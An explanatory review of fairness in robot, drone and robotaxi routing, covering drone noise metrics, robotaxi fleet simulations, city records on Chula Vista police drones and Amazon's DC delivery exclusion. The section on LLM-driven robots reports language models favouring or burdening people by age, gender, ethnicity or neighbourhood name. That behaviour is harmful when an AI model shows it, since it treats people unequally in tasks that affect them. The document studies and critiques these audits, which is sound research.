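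For one quarter of an hour in the afternoon, the total was 13,728 person-seconds with a threshold of 40 decibels and 461 with the local road noise level as the threshold. The worst time of day was about 3 pm with the fixed threshold and about 11 am with the local one, so an operator who wanted to spread flights fairly over the day would reschedule different flights depending on the threshold. The local threshold accounts for masking because it excludes any drone quieter than the traffic.

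The total also counts only people who are outdoors, so it leaves out someone who is ill in bed or works from home with the window open. If older people spend more of the day indoors, a planner using the metric would tend to underestimate their share of the burden.

Flying a drone higher to reduce noise can bother more people by its presence, because it is visible from further away. Baena and colleagues estimated that a drone at 84 metres would bother 9,026 people in this way, compared with 5,496 for one at 35 metres. Flying higher also does not always reduce noise. One flight at 73 metres exposed 2,244 people to more than 40 decibels, while a flight at 38 metres on a similar path exposed 1,317. Baena and colleagues attribute this mainly to small climbs and descents, which make a drone louder.

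They call for equity in who bears the negative effects of drones, but their equity results cover only the time saved by medical deliveries between hospitals, which averaged 8.3 minutes. Other planners measure the total burden but not how it is distributed. For example, *Delivery route optimization for network efficiency* (Henry, Guitart and colleagues, 2025) balances delivery distance against the estimated number of people whom drone noise would highly annoy. That number doesn't depend on whether those people live all over the city or on a single street.

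Complaints are another possible measure, and they already influence routes. According to *Drone Delivery Could Cut Pollution. Can Communities Live With the Noise?* by Inside Climate News, a software executive who worked from home in Richardson, Texas, bought a tracker and recorded nearly nine Amazon drones an hour over his neighbourhood on a January day. Amazon later raised its minimum altitude from 150 feet to 225 and moved flights away from the area. This was a reasonable response to a real nuisance, but a general policy of responding to complaints this way would favour people who have the time and equipment to document the noise. A planner that minimised expected complaints would have the same bias.

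### Measuring delay in a robotaxi fleet

Robotaxis can also burden their own passengers by getting in one another's way. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated fleets on the road networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, using starting points and destinations from the cities' taxi records. Roads and junctions have limited capacity, so at each step a car either moves along one section of road or waits. A program called the coordinator directs the whole fleet, deciding which cars move and which routes they follow.

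Hu and colleagues use three measures:

- **Slowdown** is a trip's actual travel time divided by the time the shortest route would take on empty roads. A 10-minute trip that takes 15 minutes has a slowdown of 1.5. The same five-minute wait on a 50-minute trip gives only 1.1.
- **Length-group disparity** shows whether short and long trips get different service. The researchers sort trips into ten equal groups by their empty-road time, calculate the mean slowdown of each group, and take the standard deviation of the ten means.
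- **Spatial inequity** shows whether some areas do worse than trip length can explain. The researchers subtract the mean for its length group from each trip's slowdown, average what is left over each taxi zone, and take the standard deviation across zones. They do this once by where trips start and once by where they end.

In all three cities, spatial inequity grew with the number of cars and was larger when trips were grouped by origin than by destination. Inequity by trip length followed no such pattern. In San Francisco, for instance, sending every car along its shortest route penalised long trips, while two more sophisticated coordinators penalised short ones.

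The main comparison used one car per network node, or 4,594 cars in Manhattan, 10,147 in San Francisco and 18,702 in Chicago. GLC is an ordinary coordinator that combines shortest routes with local rules for resolving conflicts. FAIR-RD aims for fairness by giving priority to the trips that are furthest behind. SPARE is Hu and colleagues' own method. Lower values are better throughout the table. The first column of numbers gives the fleet's total travel time divided by what it would be on empty roads.

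| City and coordinator | Total time ratio | Mean slowdown | Disparity by length | Inequity by origin | Inequity by destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, FAIR-RD | 3.93 | 4.56 | 1.588 | 1.316 | 0.761 |
| Manhattan, GLC | 3.57 | 3.45 | 0.381 | 1.013 | 0.487 |
| Manhattan, SPARE | 2.81 | 2.84 | 0.123 | 0.561 | 0.262 |
| Chicago, FAIR-RD | 17.22 | 20.51 | 7.858 | 5.054 | 3.833 |
| Chicago, GLC | 15.63 | 17.31 | 5.672 | 4.540 | 2.420 |
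| Chicago, SPARE | 15.36 | 17.09 | 5.672 | 4.163 | 2.351 |
| San Francisco, FAIR-RD | 4.41 | 5.68 | 2.656 | 1.275 | 1.059 |
| San Francisco, GLC | 4.10 | 4.60 | 1.343 | 1.233 | 0.837 |
| San Francisco, SPARE | 4.03 | 4.51 | 1.298 | 1.199 | 0.806 |

FAIR-RD did worse than GLC on every measure in every city. In Manhattan, its disparity by length was four times GLC's. The difference by origin in San Francisco was only about 3 per cent, but the other differences were substantial. Under FAIR-RD, trips from Manhattan's worst-served region had 3.4 times the slowdown of trips from the best-served one, compared with 2.4 times under GLC.

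### Why giving way to delayed cars backfired

Suppose ten cars reach a junction that lets one through at each step. The first does not wait, the second waits one step, and the last waits nine, for a total of 45 steps. Changing the order changes who waits but not the total. If five of the cars instead take a detour that adds two steps, each route has a queue of five with 10 steps of waiting, and the detours add 10 more. The total delay falls to 30 steps, and no car loses more than six.

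FAIR-RD can only change the order in which cars go, which explains why it doesn't relieve congestion but not why it increases disparity. A likely reason for the increase is that FAIR-RD prioritises cars by accumulated delay, while Hu and colleagues measure disparity by proportional delay. Suppose a car on a 60-minute trip is 10 minutes late and a car on a 5-minute trip is 5 minutes late. FAIR-RD lets the car on the longer trip go first. Waiting another minute raises the short trip's slowdown (total time divided by time without delay) from 2 to 2.2, whereas it would have raised the long trip's from 1.17 to 1.18. Long trips have more time to build up delay, so the rule will tend to favour them.

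The figures fit this explanation. The fleet's total time ratio gives long trips more weight, while the mean slowdown counts every trip equally. If short and long trips were slowed in the same proportion, the two numbers would be the same. They are close under GLC in Manhattan, at 3.57 and 3.45. Under FAIR-RD the mean slowdown is 4.56 and the total time ratio is 3.93, so short trips must be slowed proportionally more than long ones. The gap is also wider under FAIR-RD than under GLC in the other two cities.

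The fairness rule may not account for the whole difference between FAIR-RD and GLC, because the two may differ in other ways. Running GLC with and without priority for delayed cars would be a cleaner test. The choice of baseline also matters. In Chicago, sending every car along its shortest route produced an inequity by origin of 10.3, twice that of FAIR-RD.

Hu and colleagues also tested interpolated traffic assignment, which plans all the routes before the cars set off. Its setting ranges from giving each car its own fastest route to minimising the fleet's total travel time. The setting made little difference in Manhattan. Inequity by origin stayed between 0.94 and 1.00, about the same as under GLC, and disparity by length stayed between 0.66 and 0.75, well above the GLC level. Routes fixed in advance cannot respond to queues that form later. On the larger networks of Chicago and San Francisco,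 the calculation did not finish within two hours.

### Sending delayed cars another way

SPARE lets some of the cars change route during the trip. It works as follows:

1. Whenever a car cannot move, the program adds one to that car's delay and one to the count of waits at its junction.
2. At regular intervals, the program halves all the junction counts, so that recent queues matter more than old ones.
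3. It selects the cars with the largest accumulated delay, up to a fixed number.
4. It gives each of them a new route. A section of road costs 1 plus the count at the junction it leads to, so the planner avoids places where cars have recently been waiting.

In Manhattan, SPARE cut total travel time by 21 per cent compared with GLC, disparity by length by 68 per cent and inequity by origin by 45 per cent. The gains were far smaller in Chicago and San Francisco, where total travel time fell by less than 2 per cent. Inequity by origin fell by 8 per cent in Chicago and 3 per cent in San Francisco, and disparity by length did not change in Chicago. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger gains in Manhattan to its congestion being concentrated at a few bottlenecks with usable alternatives nearby. In Chicago, an older coordinator called PIBT had lower inequity by origin than SPARE (3.83 against 4.16),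 although its trips took longer overall.

Hu and colleagues then removed parts of SPARE to see which mattered. In Manhattan, choosing randomly among the delayed cars instead of picking the most delayed barely changed the results, and slightly lowered inequity by origin. When the program picked the most delayed cars but ignored congestion in planning their new routes, almost all of the improvement disappeared. Manhattan's fleet therefore became fairer almost entirely because there was less delay overall, rather than because the most delayed cars were rerouted first. The ranking mattered more in Chicago, where total travel time was higher with random selection than with no rerouting.

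SPARE guarantees that each new route is optimal given the queues recorded at that moment. Hu and colleagues note that this does not guarantee a shorter trip or less inequity, because other cars may form new queues in the meantime.

### A better algorithm or more than a metric

FAIR-RD, a coordinator designed for fairness, left both short trips and badly served areas worse off. But it never optimised the measures by which Hu and colleagues judged it. It gives priority to individual cars according to how late they are, and has no information about length groups or taxi zones. Its failure shows that a rule aimed at one kind of fairness can make another kind worse, which is a good reason to check several measures before deploying a fleet. Hu and colleagues did not test a coordinator that directly minimises length-group disparity and spatial inequity, so their results do not show that one would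 fail.

SPARE's success in Manhattan counts somewhat against the bolder claim, because better route planning improved every measure without a new principle of fairness or any consultation with residents. For this kind of congestion, the fleet mostly needed a better algorithm. The noise simulations are stronger evidence that a metric leaves something out, because even when the planners reach their targets, people can still disagree about whether drones should fly over the loud street or the quiet one.

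It is uncertain how far the fleet results apply to real streets. The simulations started all trips at the same moment as a deliberate stress test. With a mean slowdown of 17, a 10-minute trip in simulated Chicago takes almost three hours, which is too slow for a working taxi service. Real demand arrives gradually, and spatial inequity was lower in the simulations with fewer cars. The spatial inequity measure also gives every taxi zone equal weight, so a zone with a few badly delayed trips can raise the score as much as a busy zone.

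Hu and colleagues used no demographic data and describe their measures as operational, so the results do not show whether the slow zones were poor or rich, or which ethnic groups lived there. Researchers could compare the zones with census data, as Brandão and colleagues did for Oxford, but taxi passengers may differ from the other residents of a zone. The taxi records may also reflect past bias in who got a taxi, and a neighbourhood that taxis have always avoided would contribute hardly any trips. The audit begins once a passenger's trip is under way, so it does not count the wait for a car.

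## Tests of robots that let a language model choose the route

The robotaxi coordinators had no data on passengers' age or ethnicity, but a robot that takes instructions in words may well have such data. Some robots now pass requests to a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) and act on its answer. Many of these models also accept images, including maps. A person's name affects a conventional planner's route only if a programmer includes it in the cost function, but any word in a language model's prompt (the text it receives) can change its answer.

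### How personal details get into the prompt

Sometimes the task requires personal details. In *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated drones searching a wilderness for missing people. A language model reads the terrain map and the victims' profiles and gives each map cell a priority from 0 to 1. An ordinary optimiser then assigns drones to the highest-priority cells. If a distress call mentions a seven-year-old, the model can rule out places too far away for a child to have walked. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the priorities favour any group.

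Other details are in the prompt because the robot stores them. The planner in *CarryOn* (2026), a system for home robots, saves lasting facts about its users' identities, and its prompt includes these facts for everyone who shares the robot. The model may then use them in tasks where they are irrelevant, relying on any associations it has learned between ages, names or nationalities and other traits.

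### One document, two offices

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, tested a language model's choice of route in a simulated delivery. Their program turns a 3D scan of a real building into a floor plan, and A* finds a route to each of two human-resources officers. The language model receives both maps, the type of document (maternity, holiday or sick leave) and the officers' profiles, "Tom, 25 years old, Asian" and "Mary, 55 years old, American". The two offices are equally far away, so choosing a route amounts to choosing between the officers.

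Over 100 runs, three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1) consistently chose Mary, whatever the document. Liu and colleagues count each delivery as extra work for the recipient. They suggest that Mary's age, gender and background made her seem more experienced, but they did not test this explanation.

In a second experiment, the robot had parcels for two people at equal distances, one with a low complaint rate and one with a high rate. Each model was consistent about whom to serve first, but o1 made the opposite choice from the other two. According to the paper's text, o1 served the frequent complainer first, but according to the figure caption, it served the other person first. A complaint rate is not a protected characteristic, though Liu and colleagues note that people's readiness to complain may depend on their culture.

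### Measuring the gap as a ratio

Liu and colleagues measure unfairness by

L = log max ( E[g | x, a] / E[g | x, a′] ),

where g is the burden or benefit a decision brings someone, x is the context, such as the type of document, and a and a′ are two people's sensitive details. The maximum is over all contexts and pairs. If Mary gets 80 per cent of the documents and Tom gets 20, L is log 4, or 1.39. If Tom gets none, L is infinite.

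A second version averages over contexts before comparing, which can hide differences. Suppose Mary gets 80 per cent of the maternity documents, 50 per cent of the sick-leave documents and 20 per cent of the holiday documents. The averaged version is 0, but L is 1.39.

For the parcels, g is waiting time. The robot returns to the depot after the first delivery. If each leg takes five minutes, one person waits five minutes and the other waits 15, so L is log 3, or about 1.10. A robot moving at half the speed would get the same score, because L depends only on the ratio of the two waiting times.

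### Randomising the personal details

The proposed remedy is to scramble the sensitive details with differential privacy before they reach the model. Differential privacy is a standard method of limiting what can be learned about a person from data. In its simplest form, any given scrambled profile must be at most e^ε times as likely for one person as for another, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

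This also limits unfairness. Let f(ã) be the expected burden when the model reads the scrambled profile ã. Someone with true details a then has an expected burden of

Σ P(ã | a) f(ã).

Replacing a with a′ changes each probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so the sum also changes by at most that factor, and L ≤ ε. The general bound is

L ≤ ε + log(1 + (D + δγ)/τ).

Here δ is the amount by which the privacy guarantee may fall short, γ is the largest possible burden, τ is the smallest expected burden, and D is the most that the burden of a single decision can vary between people. The proof assumes that the context is independent of the sensitive details.

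In the experiment, each detail stays true with probability p and otherwise switches to the other person's. Liu and colleagues give ε as p/(1 − p), but by their definition it should be the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose p is 0.7 and the model always picks the profile named Mary, or chooses at random if the names match. The real Mary is the only "Mary" 49 per cent of the time and the names match 42 per cent of the time, so she gets 70 per cent of the documents. L is then log(7/3), or 0.85, which equals ε. But the program scrambles name, age and race separately, so ε for a whole profile is three times as large, which permits a ratio of almost 13 to 1.

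In 50 runs at each setting, the gap between Tom and Mary shrank for all three models as ε fell. Scrambling also reduced unfairness in the parcel experiment. Scrambling the document type instead had no clear benefit and sometimes increased the gap.

The bound covers only differences that the scrambled details cause. If a model always chose the second office regardless of the profiles, the guarantee would hold and Mary would still get every document. Scrambling can also destroy useful information, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In the wilderness search, replacing the child's age with an adult's could send drones to places the child could not have reached. In the office, the robot needs neither age nor race, so an engineer could delete both. Whether planners should see group data at all is a wider question.

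### Why Mary?

The office experiment shows a strong and consistent preference, but it can't identify the cause because it compares only one pair of people, Mary and Tom, who differ in age, gender and origin. Being chosen may also be as much a sign of trust as a burden.

The prompt is another possible cause. It includes a sample answer to show the required format, and in that sample the robot goes to the second officer, Mary. The sample in the parcel experiment also puts the second recipient first. Liu and colleagues do not report swapping the order of the profiles or changing the sample. However, their randomisation results suggest that the profiles mattered too. A model that only copied the sample would have kept choosing the second office after the details were scrambled, and the gap would not have shrunk.

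A better experiment would not be difficult. It could combine two names, two ages and two origins into eight profiles and compare every pair in both orders, which takes 56 prompts for each type of document. The sample answer could leave the choice blank.

### Changing one trait at a time

An earlier audit, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), avoids some of these problems. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B short descriptions of robot tasks, usually changing one trait of the person at a time, and recorded the probability of each possible action. When a robot had to choose between two people, they averaged the results over both orders of the pair.

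In the hotel task, where a robot decides whose luggage to carry, GPT-3.5 almost always chose a disabled guest over a non-disabled one. Its average preference for white guests was only 7 percentage points, but its choices changed with the label used for the other group. It favoured guests labelled "Black" or "Romani" over white guests, but favoured white guests over those labelled "African-American" or "Gypsy". An operator who tested only one label for each group could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which guests the model favours.

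When GPT-3.5 set priorities for a rescue robot, it tended to assign low priority to people described as white or able-bodied. Azeem and colleagues consider this mostly positive, since disasters often hit disadvantaged groups harder. When Mistral rated risk for a security patrol robot, it labelled Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people "high risk" with a probability of at least 70 per cent. A patrol robot that used those labels to choose whom to follow would burden these groups for no good reason.

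The discrimination tests used text prompts, with no map or physical robot, and covered only GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which are now old. The journal version appeared in October 2025 with Hundt as first author. In a Carnegie Mellon announcement the next month, Lindahl (2025) called robots powered by popular AI models "currently unsafe for general purpose real-world use". That claim is too strong as a statement about discrimination by the models of late 2025, which these tests did not cover.

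In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) asked GPT-4o and three other models, in four languages, whom a robot should help first, and collected 57,600 decisions. GPT-4o often favoured a homeless patient over a chief executive for rehabilitation, but a celebrity over an ordinary traveller for rebooking a ticket. It gave the same answer in all 100 runs in 64 per cent of its test conditions, so the consistency in Liu and colleagues' experiment is not unusual for this model.

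Ng and Kasneci mainly asked whether the models' choices varied between countries in the same way as people's choices in an earlier survey about self-driving cars. They found almost no match, but matching the survey is a poor measure of fairness. A robot that copied a country's preference for high-status people would match it better and still treat poorer people worse.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the office experiment with newer models, although roboticists already use them. For example, the home robot in *PARAssist* (2026) plans with GPT-5.4. The closest evidence on single traits comes from hiring:

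- *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) compared identically qualified candidates and found that five models gave those with women's names slightly higher scores overall. GPT-4o had the strongest preference, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that ten of 13 models favoured women, by at most 5.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gender gap.
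- Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, changed only the name across decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage. The consistent effects were small and confined to hiring, where names typical of white men scored lowest.

Gender may therefore explain part of GPT-4o's preference for Mary. These gaps are much smaller than 100 to 0, but a forced choice can magnify a small preference. If a model always rates Mary slightly above Tom and the robot can visit only one of them, Mary gets every document. The newer models' smaller gaps are encouraging, but they don't guarantee an even split when a robot has to choose.

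### Neighbourhood names

Place names can carry information about ethnicity even when a prompt mentions no individual. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven models to rate from 1 to 10 how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. A robot's planner could easily use such ratings to decide which streets to avoid.

In Los Angeles, Nguyen and Lin compared 28 pairs of neighbourhoods with similar rates of violent crime but very different proportions of Hispanic residents. Every model rated the more Hispanic neighbourhoods as less safe, by an average of 1.19 points for GPT-4o-mini, 1.87 for GPT-4o and 2.30 for DeepSeek V4, a 2026 model. The bias persisted in a separate analysis that controlled for income. In Chicago, crime and the share of Black residents rise together so closely that Nguyen and Lin could not separate the effects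 of the two.

When the prompt gave coordinates instead of names, the Los Angeles gap disappeared for six of the seven models. But their ratings then barely varied between neighbourhoods, so they no longer distinguished dangerous places from safe ones. Randomising the name would have the same drawback. Telling GPT-4o-mini how each neighbourhood's crime rate ranked within the city did not remove the bias. A planner would do better to take its safety ratings directly from crime data, though those data are also biased.

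A model's answer can depend on who is asking as well as on the place. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) found that naming a race or ethnicity in the prompt changed how models classified the same street photographs. Across 56 cities, adding "Native American" shifted the results by 6 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and by 38 for LLaVA, an older open model.

### Learning to navigate from people

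Robots can also learn bias from people's movements. Engineers often train robots on recordings of pedestrians so that they keep a comfortable distance and pass politely. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, argue that a robot trained this way can copy discrimination too. For example, if the people in the recordings keep farther away from some pedestrians because of their ethnicity, a robot that imitates them well will do the same.

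Hurtado and colleagues support this with three case studies of service and care robots and with examples of bias in other learning systems, such as face recognition. They do not measure discrimination by a trained robot. They propose "relearning", in which the robot checks its own decisions for systematic bias after deployment and updates its navigation model. This requires a fairness measure, and they note that learned navigation has no standard one.

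Results from Azeem and colleagues hint that the worry is realistic, although their models learned from text rather than from pedestrians. When asked what distance different people would prefer, GPT-3.5 predicted "far" only for an autistic person. A direct test would train a robot on recorded pedestrians and compare how much space it gives people who walk in the same way but differ in one visible trait.

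## Records from services operating in cities

In the city services with the best public records, people made most of the decisions that affected fairness. A police officer sends a drone to an address, a manager removes a postcode from a delivery area, and a school board adopts a computer-generated timetable. These records describe real residents, but none of the cities ran the same service twice with different planners, so it is harder than in a simulation to tell why one district fared worse than another.

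### Police drones over Chula Vista

Chula Vista, a city of about 275,000 people south of San Diego, began sending drones to emergency calls in October 2018, before any other American city. In *The Age of the Drone Police Is Here* (WIRED, 2024), Dhruv Mehrotra and Jesse Marx compared the city's drone flights with census blocks and emergency calls. They used nearly 10,000 flight records from July 2021 to September 2023, containing more than 22.3 million coordinates.

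Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times*, a summary of the findings, reports that an average police drone flight passed over 13 blocks with about 4,700 residents. At that rate, the average resident was under a flight path about 170 times in 27 months. But a typical block on the west side, which is working-class and largely immigrant, had drones overhead for ten times as long as a typical block on the east side.

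A person chose where these drones went. Government Technology's *Drone Cops* describes an officer at police headquarters who listens to emergency calls as they come in and decides independently whether to launch. The police chief told the Police Executive Research Forum (2023) that the operator can enter the address and a drone will fly there. The path is probably close to a straight line from the launch pad, and neither description suggests that anyone considers who lives underneath.

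Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024) reports that police say the drones answer emergency calls and do not look for suspicious activity at random. According to the Chula Vista Police Department's *Drone Program* page, the west of the city makes up roughly 30 per cent of its area but produces about 70 per cent of its priority calls, because it is dense and has many businesses. Mehrotra and Marx confirmed that the number of calls largely explains the difference in exposure.

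Calls may not explain all of the tenfold difference WIRED found in drone time per block. On the department's figures, a square kilometre in the west has about 5.4 times as many priority calls as one in the east. The comparison is rough because blocks vary in size, and the calls that suit a drone may be more concentrated in the west than priority calls in general. The east also got its first launch sites only in 2021, with citywide coverage by November, so drones could reach the west more easily during the first few months of WIRED's data.

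Officers' choices could also have contributed. Drones went to only about 7 per cent of requests for service, though they went to nearly half of the incidents with reports of armed people and about a quarter of those related to violent crime. That leaves officers a lot of discretion. An officer could answer only genuine calls and still send a drone for loud music in the west but not in the east.

About a tenth of the flights had no stated purpose and matched no relevant call, and nearly 400 never came within half a mile of any call from the previous half-hour. These flights need explaining, but they can't account for most of the gap. Removing a tenth of the flights, all from the west, would still leave a gap of about nine to one, assuming that the two sides of the city have similar numbers of blocks and that all flights last equally long. The department also listed 498 flights as responses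 to an "unknown problem". Sergeant Anthony Molina told Government Technology that this label can refer to a call in which the caller only screamed, and that the police have begun using clearer labels.

### At the scene and on the way there

A drone sent to an emergency call usually flies to someone who asked for help, but it passes over people who didn't, and most of them gain nothing from that flight. Verónica Marquez, a teacher, told CalMatters (2024) that drones had passed over her home or within two blocks of it at least 15 times in six months. The reasons ranged from suspicious vehicles to assault with a deadly weapon.

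The share of exposure that happens in transit depends on whether it is measured in people or minutes. Suppose a drone crosses 12 blocks in two minutes, hovers over an emergency in a thirteenth for ten minutes, and returns the same way. The thirteenth block gets 10 of the 14 minutes, or 71 per cent. But if the blocks have equal populations, 92 per cent of the people the drone flies over live in the other 12. WIRED's figure of 4,700 residents therefore probably consists mostly of people along the route, while its tenfold gap in exposure time may mostly reflect where the calls came from.

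A path planner could reduce exposure only on the way to the scene, for instance by sending the drone along a main road or launching it from a different roof. Every flight from a launch pad starts and ends over the blocks beside it, no matter who called. The simulated fire-service drones in Detroit were similarly concentrated around their stations. To reduce exposure at the scene, the police would have to decline calls or leave sooner.

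A drone may also fly over people without filming them. Mehrotra and Marx reported that operators were trained to record from take-off to landing. Government Technology later described a policy of pointing the camera at the horizon on the return trip. In 2026 a police spokesman said that operators may not point the camera down unless the drone is directly over a call, according to a newspaper report reproduced in UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*. Police in nearby Oceanside point their cameras at the sky on the way to a call, inewsource reports. If officers follow such rules, the drones record far less of the people along the route, but those people still hear the drone and cannot see where its camera is pointing.

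Police drone footage would show whether officers follow the rules. Art Castañares, the publisher of a local newspaper, asked for a month of it to check police assurances that they did not spy on residents. The department refused, saying the video was investigative (The Marshall Project, 2023). Castañares sued, and the case took four years. Since it ended in August 2025, police departments across California have had to release drone footage that is not directly tied to an investigation, according to Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones*.

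Chula Vista publishes a map and a short explanation of every flight, which is more than many services offer. Telling demand from routing would take further records:

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Do officers launch more readily for calls from the west? | All calls, including those that got no drone, with their type, time and place |
| How much exposure comes from hovering at the scene? | The drone's position at each moment and the time it arrived |
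| Whom did the camera film on the way? | The camera's direction and zoom, with a sample of footage |
| Could another route have exposed fewer people? | Launch sites, permitted airspace and the number of residents in each block |

The first row should also include the hours when a pilot was on duty. In 2026 one pilot worked from 9 am to 7 pm, Monday to Thursday, and another covered weekends until midnight. If a larger share of one district's emergencies happen on weekday evenings than in other districts, that district will get fewer flights for that reason alone.

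With these records, a researcher could run several planners on the same calls and compare exposure and response times. Flight paths alone can't show what a fairness-aware planner would have done. It might have cut the time over western blocks substantially, or hardly at all if most of that time was spent at the scene.

### Help and surveillance in the same place

Reason reported that support for the drones was strongest among the lower-income residents most likely to have them overhead. One man, whose apartment complex drones had flown over more than 300 times, said they made him feel safer, especially after the police sent one to look for a stranger who had tried to kidnap his child. Other west-side residents complained about the noise or believed that drones were following them or lingering over their backyards.

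Counting every minute overhead as a burden would make the search for that suspect a harm to the neighbourhood, while counting every flight as a benefit would leave out Marquez's case. Counting exposure at the scene separately from exposure on the way helps only partly, because a person at the scene may be the caller, the suspect or a neighbour at a window.

The programme had passed 25,000 missions by 8 May 2026. The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) said that drones had arrived first 17,170 times and had removed the need to send patrol officers 4,629 times. It did not break these benefits down by district, so they can't be compared with WIRED's figures for exposure.

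The department flew drone missions less often after July 2024, according to its own milestones, although Sergeant Molina told Axios in 2025 that it had "never stopped expanding the program", including by flying more often. It flew its second 10,000 missions between March 2022 and July 2024, about 360 a month, and the next 5,000 by May 2026, about 230 a month. One likely reason is that the police had started to limit the calls they answer with drones because of privacy concerns, as Molina had told Government Technology. Mehrotra and Marx's data end in September 2023, so the tenfold gap may have changed since then.

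Software may also be taking over the choice of route from people. Chula Vista now has a drone that can launch, navigate and return to its box on its own, although officers still fly the main fleet.

### Police drones in other cities

San Francisco's police now make more than 600 drone flights a month, according to *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026). *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026), a review for Berkeley's police oversight board, found that San Francisco's flights were concentrated in the Tenderloin, the Mission, SoMa and Bayview, which it describes as the areas with the most minority and low-income residents. The review does not compare the flights with the number of calls from each area, so it is weaker evidence of unfair treatment than the Chula Vista analysis. It also reports that 78 per cent of the missions concerned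 property crime. If so, the police could cut many flights without neglecting people in immediate danger.

Maftah advised Berkeley to reject its police department's drone proposal. If the city went ahead, she wanted a cap on deployments in each census tract and a demographic log of flights. The log would be useful, but the cap could leave someone reporting a gunman without a drone because the tract had used up its flights for the month. A cap only on flights that pass over a tract on the way elsewhere would avoid this, and the police could meet it by changing routes.

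In Grand Rapids, Michigan, flight data reassured some opponents that the police were using drones for regular operations and not to monitor ordinary residents. Dayja Tillman, a legal fellow at the American Civil Liberties Union, told The Rapidian that she was now "more concerned about where they've been using the drones". Tillman and policing experts said that the flights repeated earlier patterns of policing that harm marginalised communities. A planner that used past police records to measure demand would also repeat those patterns.

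*Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (Ortiz, 2026) describes an intense public backlash in October over warrantless surveillance and corporate overreach. Spreading drone flights evenly across a city would not address either complaint.

### Amazon's delivery areas

A delivery company's choice of which areas to serve can affect fairness more than its choice of routes within them. In 2016 Bloomberg compared the areas where Amazon offered same-day delivery with census data. It found that Black residents of cities such as Atlanta and Chicago were about half as likely as white residents to live in a neighbourhood with the service (Hadero, *Lawsuit*, 2024). In Boston, the service excluded Roxbury, a mainly Black neighbourhood, but covered the neighbourhoods on every side of it.

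Amazon replied that race played no part, and that it considered factors such as how many members of Prime, its paid subscription, lived in an area and how far away the warehouse was. Its explanation resembles the example of the drone in the divided town, where a planner that ignores age still favours the young. Distance alone is unlikely to explain why Amazon excluded an area surrounded by places it served, although a shortage of Prime members might. After the report, Amazon extended the service to Roxbury and to excluded parts of Chicago and New York. This shows that it could serve those areas, but not why it had left them out.

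Washington provides better evidence. In June 2022, Amazon stopped using its own branded trucks in two mainly Black, low-income postcodes east of the Anacostia River, 20019 and 20020, and gave the parcels to outside carriers such as UPS and the postal service. The District of Columbia sued Amazon in December 2024, alleging that it had kept this secret while charging about 48,000 Prime members there full price. The figures below come from the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*.

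| Area | Prime parcels delivered within two days |
|---|---|
| Both postcodes, 2021 | over 72% |
| 20019, in 2023 | 25% |
| 20020, in 2023 | 24% |
| Whole District, after the exclusion | over 74% |

The share of quick deliveries fell by nearly 50 percentage points in the two postcodes while it rose across the District. A general slowdown can't explain that, so the exclusion very probably caused most of the fall. Few services' records support a causal claim this well, because few include figures from before and after a known decision. Amazon pointed out that it had still delivered nearly 1.5 million products to the two postcodes within two days since 2022, but that total is compatible with three-quarters of parcels arriving late.

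The reason for the decision is harder to establish. Amazon said its "sole reason" was to protect drivers after targeted attacks on people delivering its packages. *Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits* (Washington Examiner, 2024) cites a company source who said drivers had been victims of carjackings and armed robberies in the two wards that contain the postcodes. It also reports that carjackings there doubled in 2023, but the exclusion had already begun by then, so the increase cannot have prompted it. Low demand is an unlikely motive, since nearly half of the residents were Prime members.

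The lawsuit relied on consumer protection law, so it did not settle whether the exclusion was discriminatory. The attorney general accepted that companies may change their operations to protect staff as long as they tell customers about worse service. A court testing for indirect discrimination would have asked whether Amazon could have protected its drivers less drastically, for example by avoiding certain hours or streets.

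Amazon ended the exclusion in April 2026. On 1 October the attorney general announced an $8.25 million settlement, with $7.25 million in refunds and $1 million in penalties (statement reproduced in Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *DC AG*). Affected residents will get back nearly half of the membership fees they paid during the exclusion. The settlement does not forbid future exclusions, but it requires safeguards so that customers can make informed decisions about Prime if Amazon introduces one.

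People at Amazon decided to exclude the two postcodes before any program planned a truck's route. If an engineer had then checked whether Amazon's own trucks served all their customers equally quickly, the result could have been excellent, because the postcodes were no longer in the data. The audit needs to start from a map of the whole city so that it includes the areas left out.

### Robotaxis, delivery drones and pavement robots

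Robotaxi companies also set the boundary of their service area before an algorithm assigns any cars. The boundary depends partly on regulators, the roads the companies have mapped and the customers they hope to attract. When the California Public Utilities Commission opened the way for paid robotaxi services in 2020, it required companies to report where trips began and ended, and how well they served disadvantaged communities. These reports can show which districts have few trips, but not how many people there opened the app and gave up when they saw the wait. The trip data also omit people outside the boundary.

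An address inside the boundary may still not be served. A drone that lowers parcels into gardens may be useless to people in flats, and a pavement robot cannot reach a street without dropped kerbs. An operator that counts every address inside the boundary as served would miss both problems.

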